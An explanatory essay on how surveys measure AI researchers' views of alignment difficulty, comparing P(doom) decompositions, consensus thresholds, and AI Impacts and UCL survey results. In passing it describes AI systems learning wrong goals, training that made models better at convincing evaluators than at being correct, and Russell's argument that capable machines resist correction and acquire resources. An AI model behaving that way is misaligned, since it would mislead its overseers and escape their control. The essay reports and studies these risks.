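# How Many AI Researchers Think Alignment Is Hard, and How Their Opinion Can Be Measured

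## What the claim of difficulty says and what would count as a consensus

AI alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Some researchers hold the pessimistic view that aligning or controlling advanced AI is very hard and that people may well not manage it in time. How many researchers hold this view is a separate question from whether they are right, and the relevant surveys have produced conflicting headlines. Some of the conflict arises because "alignment is hard" and "most researchers agree" can each mean several things.

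### Alignment and loss of control

Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that sat in the same place in every training level. When they moved the coin, the agent could still navigate well, but it went past the coin to the old spot. Its developers wanted it to fetch the coin, but it had learned to reach that spot, and the two goals produced the same behavior during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, uses the case to illustrate how a model can draw the wrong general lesson from its training data. Developers can also set a poor target. In another experiment the report describes, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones.

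The pessimistic view is mostly about mistakes that people cannot see. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), from Claude's developer Anthropic, compares the problem to chess: a novice cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves, though a grandmaster easily spots a novice's. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, argued similarly in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He thought most current models were "pretty well aligned", since people could still read what a model had done and correct it, but he remained very worried about later systems, whose work people may be unable to check. A researcher can therefore report good progress on today's models without implying that the problem is easy.

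Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems, though definitions vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) set a lower threshold in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, applying the term once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that much of the literature defines neither control nor what losing it would involve.

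Alignment is also distinct from control. Uuk and colleagues point out that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable. Strong enough safety measures might also contain a misaligned system, so a researcher can be pessimistic about alignment but fairly hopeful about control.

The word "alignment" also has several meanings. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three uses of it in machine learning papers: getting a system to carry out tasks reliably, keeping deployed systems from worsening social problems such as bias and misinformation, and preventing future systems from pursuing harmful goals and taking over. These aims can conflict. Reducing a model's false statements makes it more reliable, but someone worried about takeover may object that it also makes the model more capable. Two respondents could give opposite answers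 to "How hard is alignment?" even if they agree on how hard each problem is, because one is thinking of instruction-following and the other of takeover.

### Four claims that people run together

Even with the meaning fixed, the pessimistic view contains claims of very different strength:

1. **Importance:** alignment is a real and important problem.
2. **Relative difficulty:** it is harder than other problems in AI.
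3. **Lateness:** researchers will probably not solve it in time, that is, before AI systems become capable enough for failure to be dangerous.
4. **Catastrophe:** human extinction or a comparable disaster is the likely result.

Researchers can think alignment is an important problem simply because they believe that failure would be bad and that success is not automatic. To believe that a solution will come too late, they also need to forecast how fast AI and alignment research will advance. Expecting catastrophe also requires a judgment about whether people could recover from a failure.

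Suppose that out of 100 researchers, 80 accept the importance claim, 55 the relative difficulty claim, 30 the lateness claim and 10 the catastrophe claim. One newspaper could report that four in five AI researchers take the alignment problem seriously, another that nine in ten do not expect catastrophe, and both would be right. A majority for the importance claim therefore does not show that a majority expects catastrophe.

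A questionnaire can separate some of these claims. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) showed respondents a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". They then asked whether the argument identifies an important problem, how valuable it is to work on that problem today, and how hard it is compared with other problems in AI. Someone can consistently say that the problem is important and hard but that it is too early to work on it. None of the three questions covers whether a solution will arrive in time.

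A researcher can accept the most pessimistic of these claims without thinking that alignment is extremely difficult technically. Nate Soares, one of the best-known pessimists, is an example. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he called it "flatly false" that his pessimism rests on alignment being extraordinarily difficult technically. He compared alignment to mastering a new scientific field, as humanity has done many times. He worried that almost nobody was working on the central parts, and that most people would see the need only when it was too late. He expects the problem to go unsolved partly because of the problem itself and partly because of where the effort goes. A survey that asked him only about technical difficulty could make him look like a moderate.

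### Why P(doom) does not measure difficulty

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It is the number that public debate most often quotes, and it is tempting to read a high figure as "alignment is hard" and a low one as "alignment is easy". For catastrophes that come about through failed alignment, the figure is a product of three parts:

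P(doom) = P(advanced AI) × P(alignment fails, given advanced AI) × P(catastrophe, given failure)

Difficulty enters mainly through the middle part. Take two researchers, A and B, who both say "about 10%", and add two more, C and D, for comparison:

| Researcher | P(advanced AI) | P(alignment fails, given advanced AI) | P(catastrophe, given failure) | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 10% |
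| B | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 9.9% |
| C | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 45% |
| D | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.9% |

A and B disagree sharply on difficulty, even though they would appear to agree. A gives alignment a 50% chance of working but doubts that advanced AI will arrive, whereas B expects advanced AI and gives alignment an 89% chance of working. A, C and D give alignment the same chance of failure, yet their P(doom) ranges from under 1% to 45%.

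Breaking the risk into parts like this is an established method. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) assigns a probability to each premise in an argument for catastrophe by 2070. In Thorstad's account of the argument, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the first premises are that powerful AI systems that plan and act will be feasible to build and that people will have strong incentives to build them. Alignment difficulty is a separate premise: aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises, so Carlsmith can multiply them. The product was roughly 5%, and he raised it to above 10% a year later, according to the summary *Power seeking AI and existential risk*. The two totals alone don't show whether he changed his mind about alignment or about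 something else.

The middle part also reflects more than difficulty. It depends on how much time and effort people will spend, which was Soares's point, and its boundary with the last part depends on what counts as failure. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who finds alignment much easier than expected because developers can fail many times and learn from it. Someone with that belief could enter a high chance of failure and a low chance of catastrophe. They could equally decide that a failure somebody fixes doesn't count, and enter a low chance of failure. Whoever writes a question about difficulty therefore has to specify whether failures that get fixed count.

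One alternative is to ask about difficulty directly. Hubinger uses a scale by his colleague Chris Olah that runs from building a steam engine, through the Apollo program, to P versus NP, an open problem in computer science. He considers it still very possible that alignment is about as hard as the Apollo program. Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) defines its levels by which techniques would be enough to align AI, from easy cases to ones where alignment is probably impossible in practice. A researcher can place alignment on either scale without forecasting when advanced AI will arrive.

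"Doom" is also vague. *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists readings that include death within five to ten years, death within 80 to 200 years, and death soon after superintelligence, if someone builds it. One participant in the online discussion *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* complained that the term also doesn't distinguish between AI takeover, human extinction and the loss of all value in the future, which can have quite different probabilities. And doom can happen in ways that have little to do with failed alignment. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described the word as a catch-all that covers people using AI as a weapon. The essay *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* puts the chance of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6%, and the chance that AI will be used to bring about extinction or permanent disempowerment in other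 ways at about 8%.

Readers can also easily overlook the conditions attached to a claim. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects them to lose control of it permanently. He gives no probability that they will build it that way, so nobody can turn his statement into a P(doom).

### Consensus, majority and split opinion

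Wikipedia's *Scientific consensus* defines the term as the judgment of the "vast majority of active, qualified experts" on a conclusion, but gives no percentage. Health researchers have had to choose numerical thresholds because they often use the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several anonymous rounds and sees the group's answers between rounds. *Defining consensus* (Diamond, Grant and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 100 Delphi studies and found that 98 claimed to assess consensus but only 72 defined it, most often as a percentage in agreement, with a median threshold of 75%.

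The figure should be higher for a settled matter, but unanimity is too much to ask. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, 2024) tested a method for polling scientists worldwide, using the statement that a virus causes COVID-19. Of the 6,807 who answered, 93.2% agreed, according to Durham University's *Professor Peter Vickers uncovers new method to measure global scientific consensus*.

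The following definitions fit both sources well enough:

- **Consensus:** at least 75% of a named population accept a specified claim. At 90% or more the consensus is strong.
- **Majority:** more than half accept it. Between half and 75%, there is a majority but no consensus.
- **Minority:** fewer than half accept it.
- **Split opinion:** two opposed camps each hold at least a third of the population. A split can coexist with a narrow majority.

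The 75% threshold is a convention, and a different one would be defensible. Choosing it before seeing the answers matters more, because an analyst who chooses it afterwards can pick one that the data meet. Of the 287 studies reviewed in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, only 36% had clearly fixed their definition of consensus in advance. Analysts also need a rule for counting "don't know" answers. If 40% accept a claim, 30% reject it and 30% are unsure, more people accept the claim than reject it, but those who accept it are still a minority.

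Many AI surveys ask for a probability, and then the choice of summary can create or conceal agreement. The median is the middle answer once all the answers are in order. The mean adds them up and divides by the number of people. A threshold share counts how many people gave at least a certain figure. Here are four imaginary groups of eleven researchers, each asked for a P(doom):

| Answers | Median | Mean | Share at 10% or more | Share above 50% |
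|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven say 10% | 10% | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| Five say 1%, one says 10%, five say 90% | 10% | 42% | 55% | 45% |
| Six say 1%, five say 90% | 1% | 41% | 45% | 45% |
| Ten say 1%, one says 100% | 1% | 10% | 9% | 9% |

The top two groups have the same median, although one is unanimous and the other is split into two opposed camps with a single person between them. In the six-to-five group, the median would jump from 1% to 90% if one person changed sides. The mean is affected by the second camp's answers, but it can also be raised by a single outlier. In the group with ten unworried people and one very worried person, the mean is 10%, the same as in the unanimous group.

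Because people favor round numbers, a small change in the threshold can greatly change the share of people who meet it. In the unanimous group, everyone is at "10% or more" and nobody is at "more than 10%". Everyone in that group also agrees that the risk is at least 10% and that catastrophe is not likely, if "likely" means more than even odds. Grace and colleagues report the median, the mean and the share at 10% or more, which is much better than reporting only one of them. Reporting the full spread of answers is better still, because it shows the camps directly.

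### Which researchers

A percentage also needs a population. "AI researchers" may mean any of these:

- **Conference authors**, people who have published at the main AI research venues, such as NeurIPS and ICML. Most work on something other than safety.
- **Safety specialists**, whose main work is AI safety, alignment or catastrophic AI risk.
- **Company staff** at the firms that build the most capable models, including engineers and managers who seldom publish.
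- **Prominent scientists**, such as prizewinners and the most cited authors, whose names carry public statements.

Superforecasters, who are chosen for their accuracy on past forecasting questions, are a useful comparison group, as are economists and other professionals. But these groups' answers cannot show what AI researchers think.

The groups overlap, since a safety specialist may work at a company and publish at NeurIPS. None of them is neutral, because people who think alignment is hard and urgent have a reason to go into safety work, and people who think advanced AI is very dangerous have a reason to avoid building it. No group is expert on all four claims either. Conference authors are well placed to compare alignment with other technical problems, but companies and governments partly determine whether a solution arrives in time and what happens if it does not. Grace and colleagues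 also caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

Pooling the groups does not solve this problem, because the result then depends on how many people from each group respond. Suppose 30% of conference authors and 80% of safety specialists accept some claim. A survey of 900 authors and 100 specialists would find 35% support, while a survey of 500 of each would find 55%.

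## Large surveys of authors at AI conferences

Conference authors are the easiest AI researchers to survey. Their names and often their email addresses appear on their papers, so a survey team can list the whole population before contacting anyone. Most of them don't work on safety, so their answers help show whether researchers outside that field also worry about alignment. Most of the evidence comes from three very similar questionnaires, run in 2016, 2022 and 2023 by academics and AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

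### Surveys from 2012 to 2019

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013 and published the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They invited 549 people, and 170 answered. On average, respondents gave about a one-in-three chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. This pooled figure is a poor guide to the field at large because only 29 respondents came from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors, while 72 had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most kinds of mental work as well as people). Those conferences attract people who already take the idea seriously.

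The next survey had a better sampling frame (the list of people a survey draws its respondents from). In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 352 answered. Their paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), also introduced questions about Stuart Russell's argument, and later surveys repeated them.

In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed researchers from the same two conferences for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). According to Grace and colleagues, the survey went to 2,652 people who had published there in 2018, and 524 took part. Respondents assigned probabilities to five possible long-run effects of advanced AI. The median probabilities were 20% for extremely good, 27% for good on balance, 16% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 2% for extremely bad, with human extinction as the example.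 (Medians for separate categories need not add up to 100%.) The 2% median for extremely bad outcomes is the lowest in this series, compared with 5% in all three AI Impacts surveys.

### The samples of 2022 and 2023

Grace and colleagues ran the 2022 survey from June 12 to August 3. They contacted a random half of the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, because they were sharing the addresses with another survey. In October 2023 they widened the survey to everyone who had published in 2022 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 92% of them. After 1,607 messages bounced or failed, 18,459 working addresses remained.

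| Survey | Sampling frame | People contacted | People who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Four groups, including conference attendees and the 100 most-cited authors | 549 | 170 |
| 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML authors of 2015 | 1,634 | 352 |
| 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors of 2018 | 2,652 | 524 |
| 2022 | Random half of NeurIPS and ICML authors of 2021 | about 4,300 | 738 |
| 2023 | Authors of 2022 at six venues | 18,459 | 2,778 |

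Adding venues to a survey can change the results even if nobody has changed their mind, because the four added venues might attract people with different views from those at NeurIPS and ICML. Grace and colleagues checked this by separately examining the 58% of their 2023 respondents who had published at the two original conferences. This group's opinions were very similar to those of the full sample, so the added venues are fairly unlikely to distort comparisons between 2022 and 2023. The roughly 85% who did not answer may still think differently from the 15% who did.

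Few respondents were specialists in the subject of the survey. In 2023, only 10.3% said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI, and 7.6% about its timing. Committed campaigners are therefore less likely to have dominated the sample, but most answers came from people who had given the question limited thought. Respondents who had thought more about the risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. This could be because thinking about the subject makes people more worried, or because worried people think about it more.

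To keep the questionnaire short, the team showed many questions only to random subsets of respondents. The whole survey had 2,778 respondents, but most of its results come from fewer people. The question on long-run outcomes had 2,704 answers in 2023, while other blocks of opinion questions typically had between about 650 and 1,350.

### The questions built on Russell's argument

The three questions about Russell's argument provide the most direct evidence on whether conference authors think alignment is hard. In a 2014 essay, *Of Myths and Moonshine*, Russell argued that if people give a very capable machine an objective that covers only some of the things they care about, it will often push the others to extreme values if that helps even slightly with the objective, since nothing in the objective counts against doing so. He added that such a machine would tend to protect itself and acquire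 resources, whatever its task, because both help it finish the task.

Respondents rated the problem after reading a summary of this argument. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, 41% of respondents called it a very important problem and another 13% placed it among the most important in the field. On difficulty, 36% called it harder than other AI problems and 21% called it much harder. Respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

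That makes 54% for high importance and 57% for greater difficulty. Both are majorities but fall well short of a 75% threshold for consensus. The majority for importance is also narrow. If 650 people had answered, random sampling error alone would be about four percentage points in either direction, which would put the true share between 50% and 58%.

The two majorities may not consist of the same people. If the same respondents answered both questions, anywhere from 11% to 54% of them could have called the problem both highly important and harder than others. Only a cross-tabulation, which counts how many respondents gave each combination of answers, could narrow that range.

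The wording supports the claim about relative difficulty and little else. Respondents compared the problem with "other problems in AI", and each had to decide which problems those were. A researcher working on an intractable problem in robotics may rate alignment as no harder than her own work and still think alignment is extremely hard. Alignment also becomes relatively harder if AI researchers solve many of the other problems, even if nobody learns anything new about alignment.

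It is also unclear which problem respondents had in mind. Russell's argument covers both badly chosen objectives in present-day systems and machines that resist correction and acquire power, so the 57% probably includes people with different worries.

The respondents had just read a summary of Russell's argument for taking the problem seriously, with no reply from anyone who disagreed, so their answers partly measure how persuasive they found him. A survey that asked the questions without the argument, or with an objection next to it, might find less support. It might also find more confusion, since many researchers would not know what the question meant, whereas the summary gave everyone the same starting point.

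#### Changes since 2016

In the 2016 survey, 39% called the problem very important (34%) or among the most important (5%), and 33% called it harder or much harder than other problems. Both shares had grown to majorities by 2023. Grace and colleagues report that the 2022 answers followed the same pattern as those of 2023, and that respondents in both later surveys rated the problem as more important, urgent and difficult than respondents in 2016 had.

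The 2022 survey closed at the beginning of August, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and well before the 2023 open letters on AI risk. Most of the change in opinion since 2016 had therefore already happened, and cannot have been a reaction to the publicity of 2023. It may have resulted from earlier progress in language models or from a change in who publishes at these conferences. The surveys cannot separate these explanations because they did not follow the same individuals over time.

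Answers to a question about safety research shifted at the same time. Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research compared with how much it does now. The share who wanted more was 49% in 2016 (of 167 respondents), 68% in 2022 (of 263) and 70% in 2023 (of 1,329). The 19-point rise from 2016 to 2022 is much too large to be sampling error, even with so few respondents, but the 2-point rise from 2022 to 2023 could easily be.

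#### Why a hard, important problem might not be more valuable to work on

Although 70% of respondents wanted more safety research, respondents in general did not think Russell's problem was more valuable to work on than other problems. Differences between the two questions could explain this. The questionnaire defined AI safety research as any AI-related research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems, rather than at making them more capable, which covers misuse and unreliable systems as well as alignment. Half of the 2023 respondents saw an additional example, about bias in AI systems, but it made no difference to the answers.

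The priority question also asked about a change from the present level. A respondent may think that society spends far too little on safety without thinking that the next hour of work on Russell's problem is worth more than an hour on something else. If the problem is so hard that present methods will make little headway, work on it today is less valuable, especially if later researchers will have better tools and real examples of advanced systems to study. This reasoning assumes there will be enough time later, so someone who expects advanced AI soon has less reason to accept it.

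Respondents' views also seem to differ somewhat from public debate. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 people to what extent misunderstandings of AI research explain people's concerns about future risks. Of these, 11% said "almost entirely" and 44% "to a large extent", compared with 11% and 48% in 2022. So a majority attributed much of the concern to misunderstanding, although a majority (54%) also rated Russell's problem as very important or higher. The two results are compatible, since "people's concerns" could refer to film scenarios about robots, and a researcher can think that the public worries about the wrong things. But the 54% should not be read as a general endorsement of public alarm.

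#### Related questions about future systems

The 2023 questionnaire added questions on particular parts of the alignment problem. In one, respondents were asked whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, meaning that the system correctly explains its internal decision-making in a way people can understand. Grace and colleagues found that 61% thought this unlikely or very unlikely, and 20% thought it likely or very likely. This matters for alignment because people who can't see why a system acts as it does will find it harder to notice that it has the wrong goal. The forecast covers only five years of progress, so a respondent could be pessimistic about 2028 and optimistic about the long run. The median respondent gave an even chance that at least some leading systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions accurately.

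Respondents also rated how likely leading AI systems were to have each of eleven traits in 2043. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance. That trait is central to the strongest version of the pessimistic view, the argument for catastrophe that Joseph Carlsmith broke into premises. Conference authors were therefore most doubtful about a step this argument relies on, but they did not reject it, since there was no consensus on this trait either.

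When 1,345 respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, misaligned goals ranked below several kinds of misuse. The spread of false information came first, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern. Ranked by how many respondents were extremely concerned, the scenario in which a powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe came seventh. The scenario in which systems with the wrong goals gradually reduce the role of humans in decisions came tenth. Grace and colleagues note that respondents might find a scenario concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. Misalignment may have ranked low because researchers think it is improbable, or because they expect it to come later than problems they can already observe.

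### The long-run outcome of advanced AI

The surveys' most widely quoted results come from a different question. Respondents were told to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (e.g. human extinction).

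| Answers on "extremely bad" outcomes | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 559 | 2,704 |
| Median probability | 5% | 5% |
| Mean probability | 14% | 9% |
| Share who gave at least 10% | 48% | 38% |

The median was 5% in both 2016 and 2023, but the mean fell by about a third between 2022 and 2023. The share of respondents who answered 10% or more also fell by ten points, which is more than sampling error can explain. That share was 48% in 2022, and if it had been just over half, the median that year would have been at least 10% instead of 5%.

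This fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI progress makes researchers steadily more worried. Between the two surveys, ChatGPT was released and prominent scientists signed public warnings, yet conference authors gave less probability to the worst outcomes. On average, they also gave slightly less probability to extremely good and extremely bad outcomes combined. The median for extremely good outcomes had already fallen from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, and it stayed at 10% in 2023.

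In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and 58% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Nearly half (48%) of those who thought good outcomes more likely also gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. They made up about a third of the whole sample and more than half of everyone who gave extremely bad outcomes that much chance. Among respondents who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. The typical respondent was uncertain and gave some weight to both extremes. Seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought extremely bad outcomes were.

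By the definitions used here, a minority of conference authors gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 10% or more, and a majority gave them 5% or more. These figures show that many researchers take the possibility of catastrophe seriously, but not that they expect it. Grace and colleagues also asked separate groups more directly about extinction or permanent disempowerment, in three questions. The share who gave a chance of 10% or more was somewhat higher, between 41% and 51% depending on the wording.

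These answers only partly reflect views about alignment. Respondents were told to assume advanced AI, so doubts about whether it will arrive should not affect their answers, unlike with an ordinary P(doom). But views about misuse and the chance of recovering from a failure still do. That may be one reason why 57% of respondents called the alignment problem harder than other AI problems, but only 38% gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 10%.

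In December 2024, AI Impacts published Ben Weinstein-Raun's reanalysis of the 2023 survey, with new charts and open-source code. The code is useful mainly because it lets other researchers check how much the results depend on choices in the analysis. This matters most for forecasts of dates, because the survey team had to fit a curve to each respondent's answers and then average the curves. That involves many more choices than calculating the share of respondents who selected an answer. The main shares for long-run outcomes are the same, apart from rounding, in the January 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues and the version published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. These include the 68% of respondents who were net optimists and the 38% to 51% who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

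### What the 2023 answers cannot show about opinion today

The 2023 survey closed on October 24, 2023, before the AI progress of 2025 and 2026. According to the preprint by Grace and colleagues, respondents gave AI an even chance of proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals within 22 years, and of solving long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems within 27. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could do either. Progress in mathematics since then has made both mathematics forecasts obsolete.

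Researchers' expectations can change quickly. In 2016, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061. In 2022 that date was 2060, and about fourteen months later it was 2047. Since the forecast moved thirteen years after about one year of progress, researchers may well hold different views after three more.

It is less clear how their views on alignment would have changed. Faster progress leaves less time to solve the problem, which supports the lateness claim. But researchers now have far more experience with capable systems, and some may have concluded that alignment is easier than they thought, as Garriga-Alonso did. Between 2022 and 2023, expected dates moved much closer while the average probability of extremely bad outcomes fell, so shorter timelines do not necessarily make conference authors more pessimistic.

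The surveys covered the lateness claim least well. The nearest evidence concerns how fast AI might improve once it does nearly all research and development itself. Grace and colleagues described an argument that this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and the median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median respondent also gave a 10% chance that AI vastly better than humans at all professions would exist two years after high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance that it would exist after thirty years. Most respondents therefore seem to have expected a period of years or decades in which people could still learn from mistakes, though many were unsure. These answers help estimate how much time there would be, but not how much alignment researchers need.

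Repeating the survey with the same questions would be the best way to find out what has changed. As of January 2026, the AI Impacts blog listed no researcher survey newer than the 2023 one, though it did list an October 2025 post answering questions about the survey's methods.

### A survey reported in November 2026

On November 7, 2026, *Digital Journal* reported on a new survey of AI researchers in the news article *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). More than half of the respondents favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. The article presents this as a sign that unease about the pace of development has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

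A survey result suggesting that AI researchers have changed their opinion would be important if the sample represents the field. But "AI researchers" could mean conference authors, safety specialists or members of an online panel, and the same percentage would mean something different for each group. The response rate and the exact wording of the questions matter just as much. Without these details, the result is a reason to check whether opinion has changed, but it can't yet be treated as a measurement of that change.

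The 2023 survey shows why a comparison would be difficult. Grace and colleagues asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future:

| Preferred rate of progress | Share in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Thus 35% preferred slower progress and 39% preferred faster progress. Support for a slowdown may have grown by at least 15 points since then, from 35% to more than half, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The 2023 question was about all AI progress, while the 2026 result concerns only frontier development. Respondents in 2023 also had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the common objection that more reckless competitors would take the lead if others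 slowed down. And the 2023 question asked what rate of progress would make respondents optimistic, which is not necessarily the rate they want a government to enforce.

Even if a survey accurately found that most researchers want slower AI progress, it would not show that most think alignment is hard. A researcher might want slower progress because she worries about jobs or about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, which 73% of respondents in 2023 considered a substantial or extreme concern. Another might think alignment is very difficult and still oppose a slowdown because he believes that safety research needs access to the most capable models or that a pause would fail.

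The 2023 answers are direct evidence that many people separate the two questions. Among those asked each question, 57% thought Russell's problem was harder than other AI problems, and only 35% preferred slower progress. If the random groups who answered the two questions held similar views, at least 22% thought the problem was harder but didn't prefer a slower pace. The true share could be much larger, since some of those who wanted slower progress may not have thought alignment was especially hard.

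## How question wording and non-response change the results

When AI Impacts surveyed conference authors in 2023, at least half gave a probability of 5% or more to AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The next summer, a team at University College London asked thousands of AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and only 3% named existential risk, which the team described as catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI. People can make the field look alarmed or calm by choosing which figure to quote. Most of the difference comes from what the two teams asked. Some of it may also come from who answered, because most of the people they invited did not respond.

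### The University College London survey

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues drew their sample from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before a journal or conference accepts them. They collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI-related categories, identified 165,226 authors and emailed a random 99,516 of them. They sent two reminders and offered no payment. The survey was open from June 20 to July 22, 2024, and the team analyzed 4,260 responses.

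This sampling frame is wider than the one AI Impacts used. It includes social scientists who study AI and people who apply it in other sciences, although 75% of respondents said their job "mostly" involved AI. About 77% worked at universities or research organizations, and 71% had PhDs. The questionnaire was only in English.

The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and left a blank box, in which 3,718 people wrote something. After an experiment with topic-modeling software proved unhelpful, the team sorted the answers by hand. One researcher read a tenth of them and drew up 65 categories. The group then discussed and refined these, ended up with 51, and gave each answer up to three. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes spending a summer as the main coder and acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories.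 These were some of the results:

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Lack of transparency ("black box") | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

No worry dominated, and the shares depend heavily on how finely the team divided the answers. Malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use are separate categories, but nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of them. Worries about advanced AI are also split, into existential risk, alignment, disempowerment (1.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and the development of superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%). These five shares add up to 12%, which is an upper limit because one answer could fall into several categories. The researchers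 whose main worry resembles the pessimistic view are therefore a small minority, between 3% and 12% depending on what one counts.

According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 54% of respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw about as many of each, and 9% saw more risks. Four in ten disagreed that people should develop AI as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed. O'Donovan and colleagues found that, among the 51% who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as a worry, compared with 1% of those who did not think it inevitable.

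### Why both results can be true of the same people

AI Impacts asked researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction, while the London team asked for the one thing that worried them most. A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI eventually causes human extinction and be certain that people are using it to spread lies today. She would belong to the half in the AI Impacts survey, but she may well answer "fake news" in the London survey, which would leave her out of the 3%.

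The question format strongly affected the London survey's results. Tech Brew reports that 77% of respondents ticked misinformation when they could choose as many harms as they liked from a list, but it came up in only 8.8% of answers to the open question, which asked for their one greatest worry. Asking for only one worry makes every concern look rarer, so the 3% figure for existential risk is not the share of researchers who take it seriously.

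The two surveys' results are also closer when their questions are more alike. When AI Impacts asked how much concern various scenarios deserved, false information ranked first, as it did in the other survey, and a catastrophe caused by badly set goals ranked well below it.

Worry doesn't usually follow expected deaths. People tend to worry about harms they can already see or do something about, and a catastrophe with no date doesn't fit either description. This weakens a reasonable objection to reconciling the results this way, which is that a 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths. Respondents who believed that figure should arguably worry about extinction more than about fake news, so perhaps those who wrote "5%" didn't quite mean it. The London result does make it harder to claim that half of AI researchers are deeply worried about extinction,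 but it doesn't show that they think the chance is negligible.

Differences between the samples could also explain part of the gap. To rule this out, a survey team would need to ask the same people both questions. In *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the AI Impacts surveys, Grace (2025) mentions another survey carried out in 2024, the year of the London fieldwork. As of May 2026, the AI Impacts blog had not posted that survey's results.

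Neither question measures how hard alignment is. A respondent can think alignment is extremely difficult and still worry more about malicious use.

### Three wordings of the extinction question

Even among questions that ask for a probability, the wording makes a difference. In 2023, Grace and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

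| What causes the catastrophe | People who answered | Median | Mean | Share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Answers to the 100-year version were slightly lower than answers to the version with no time limit, as expected, since a catastrophe within a century can't be more likely than one at any time.

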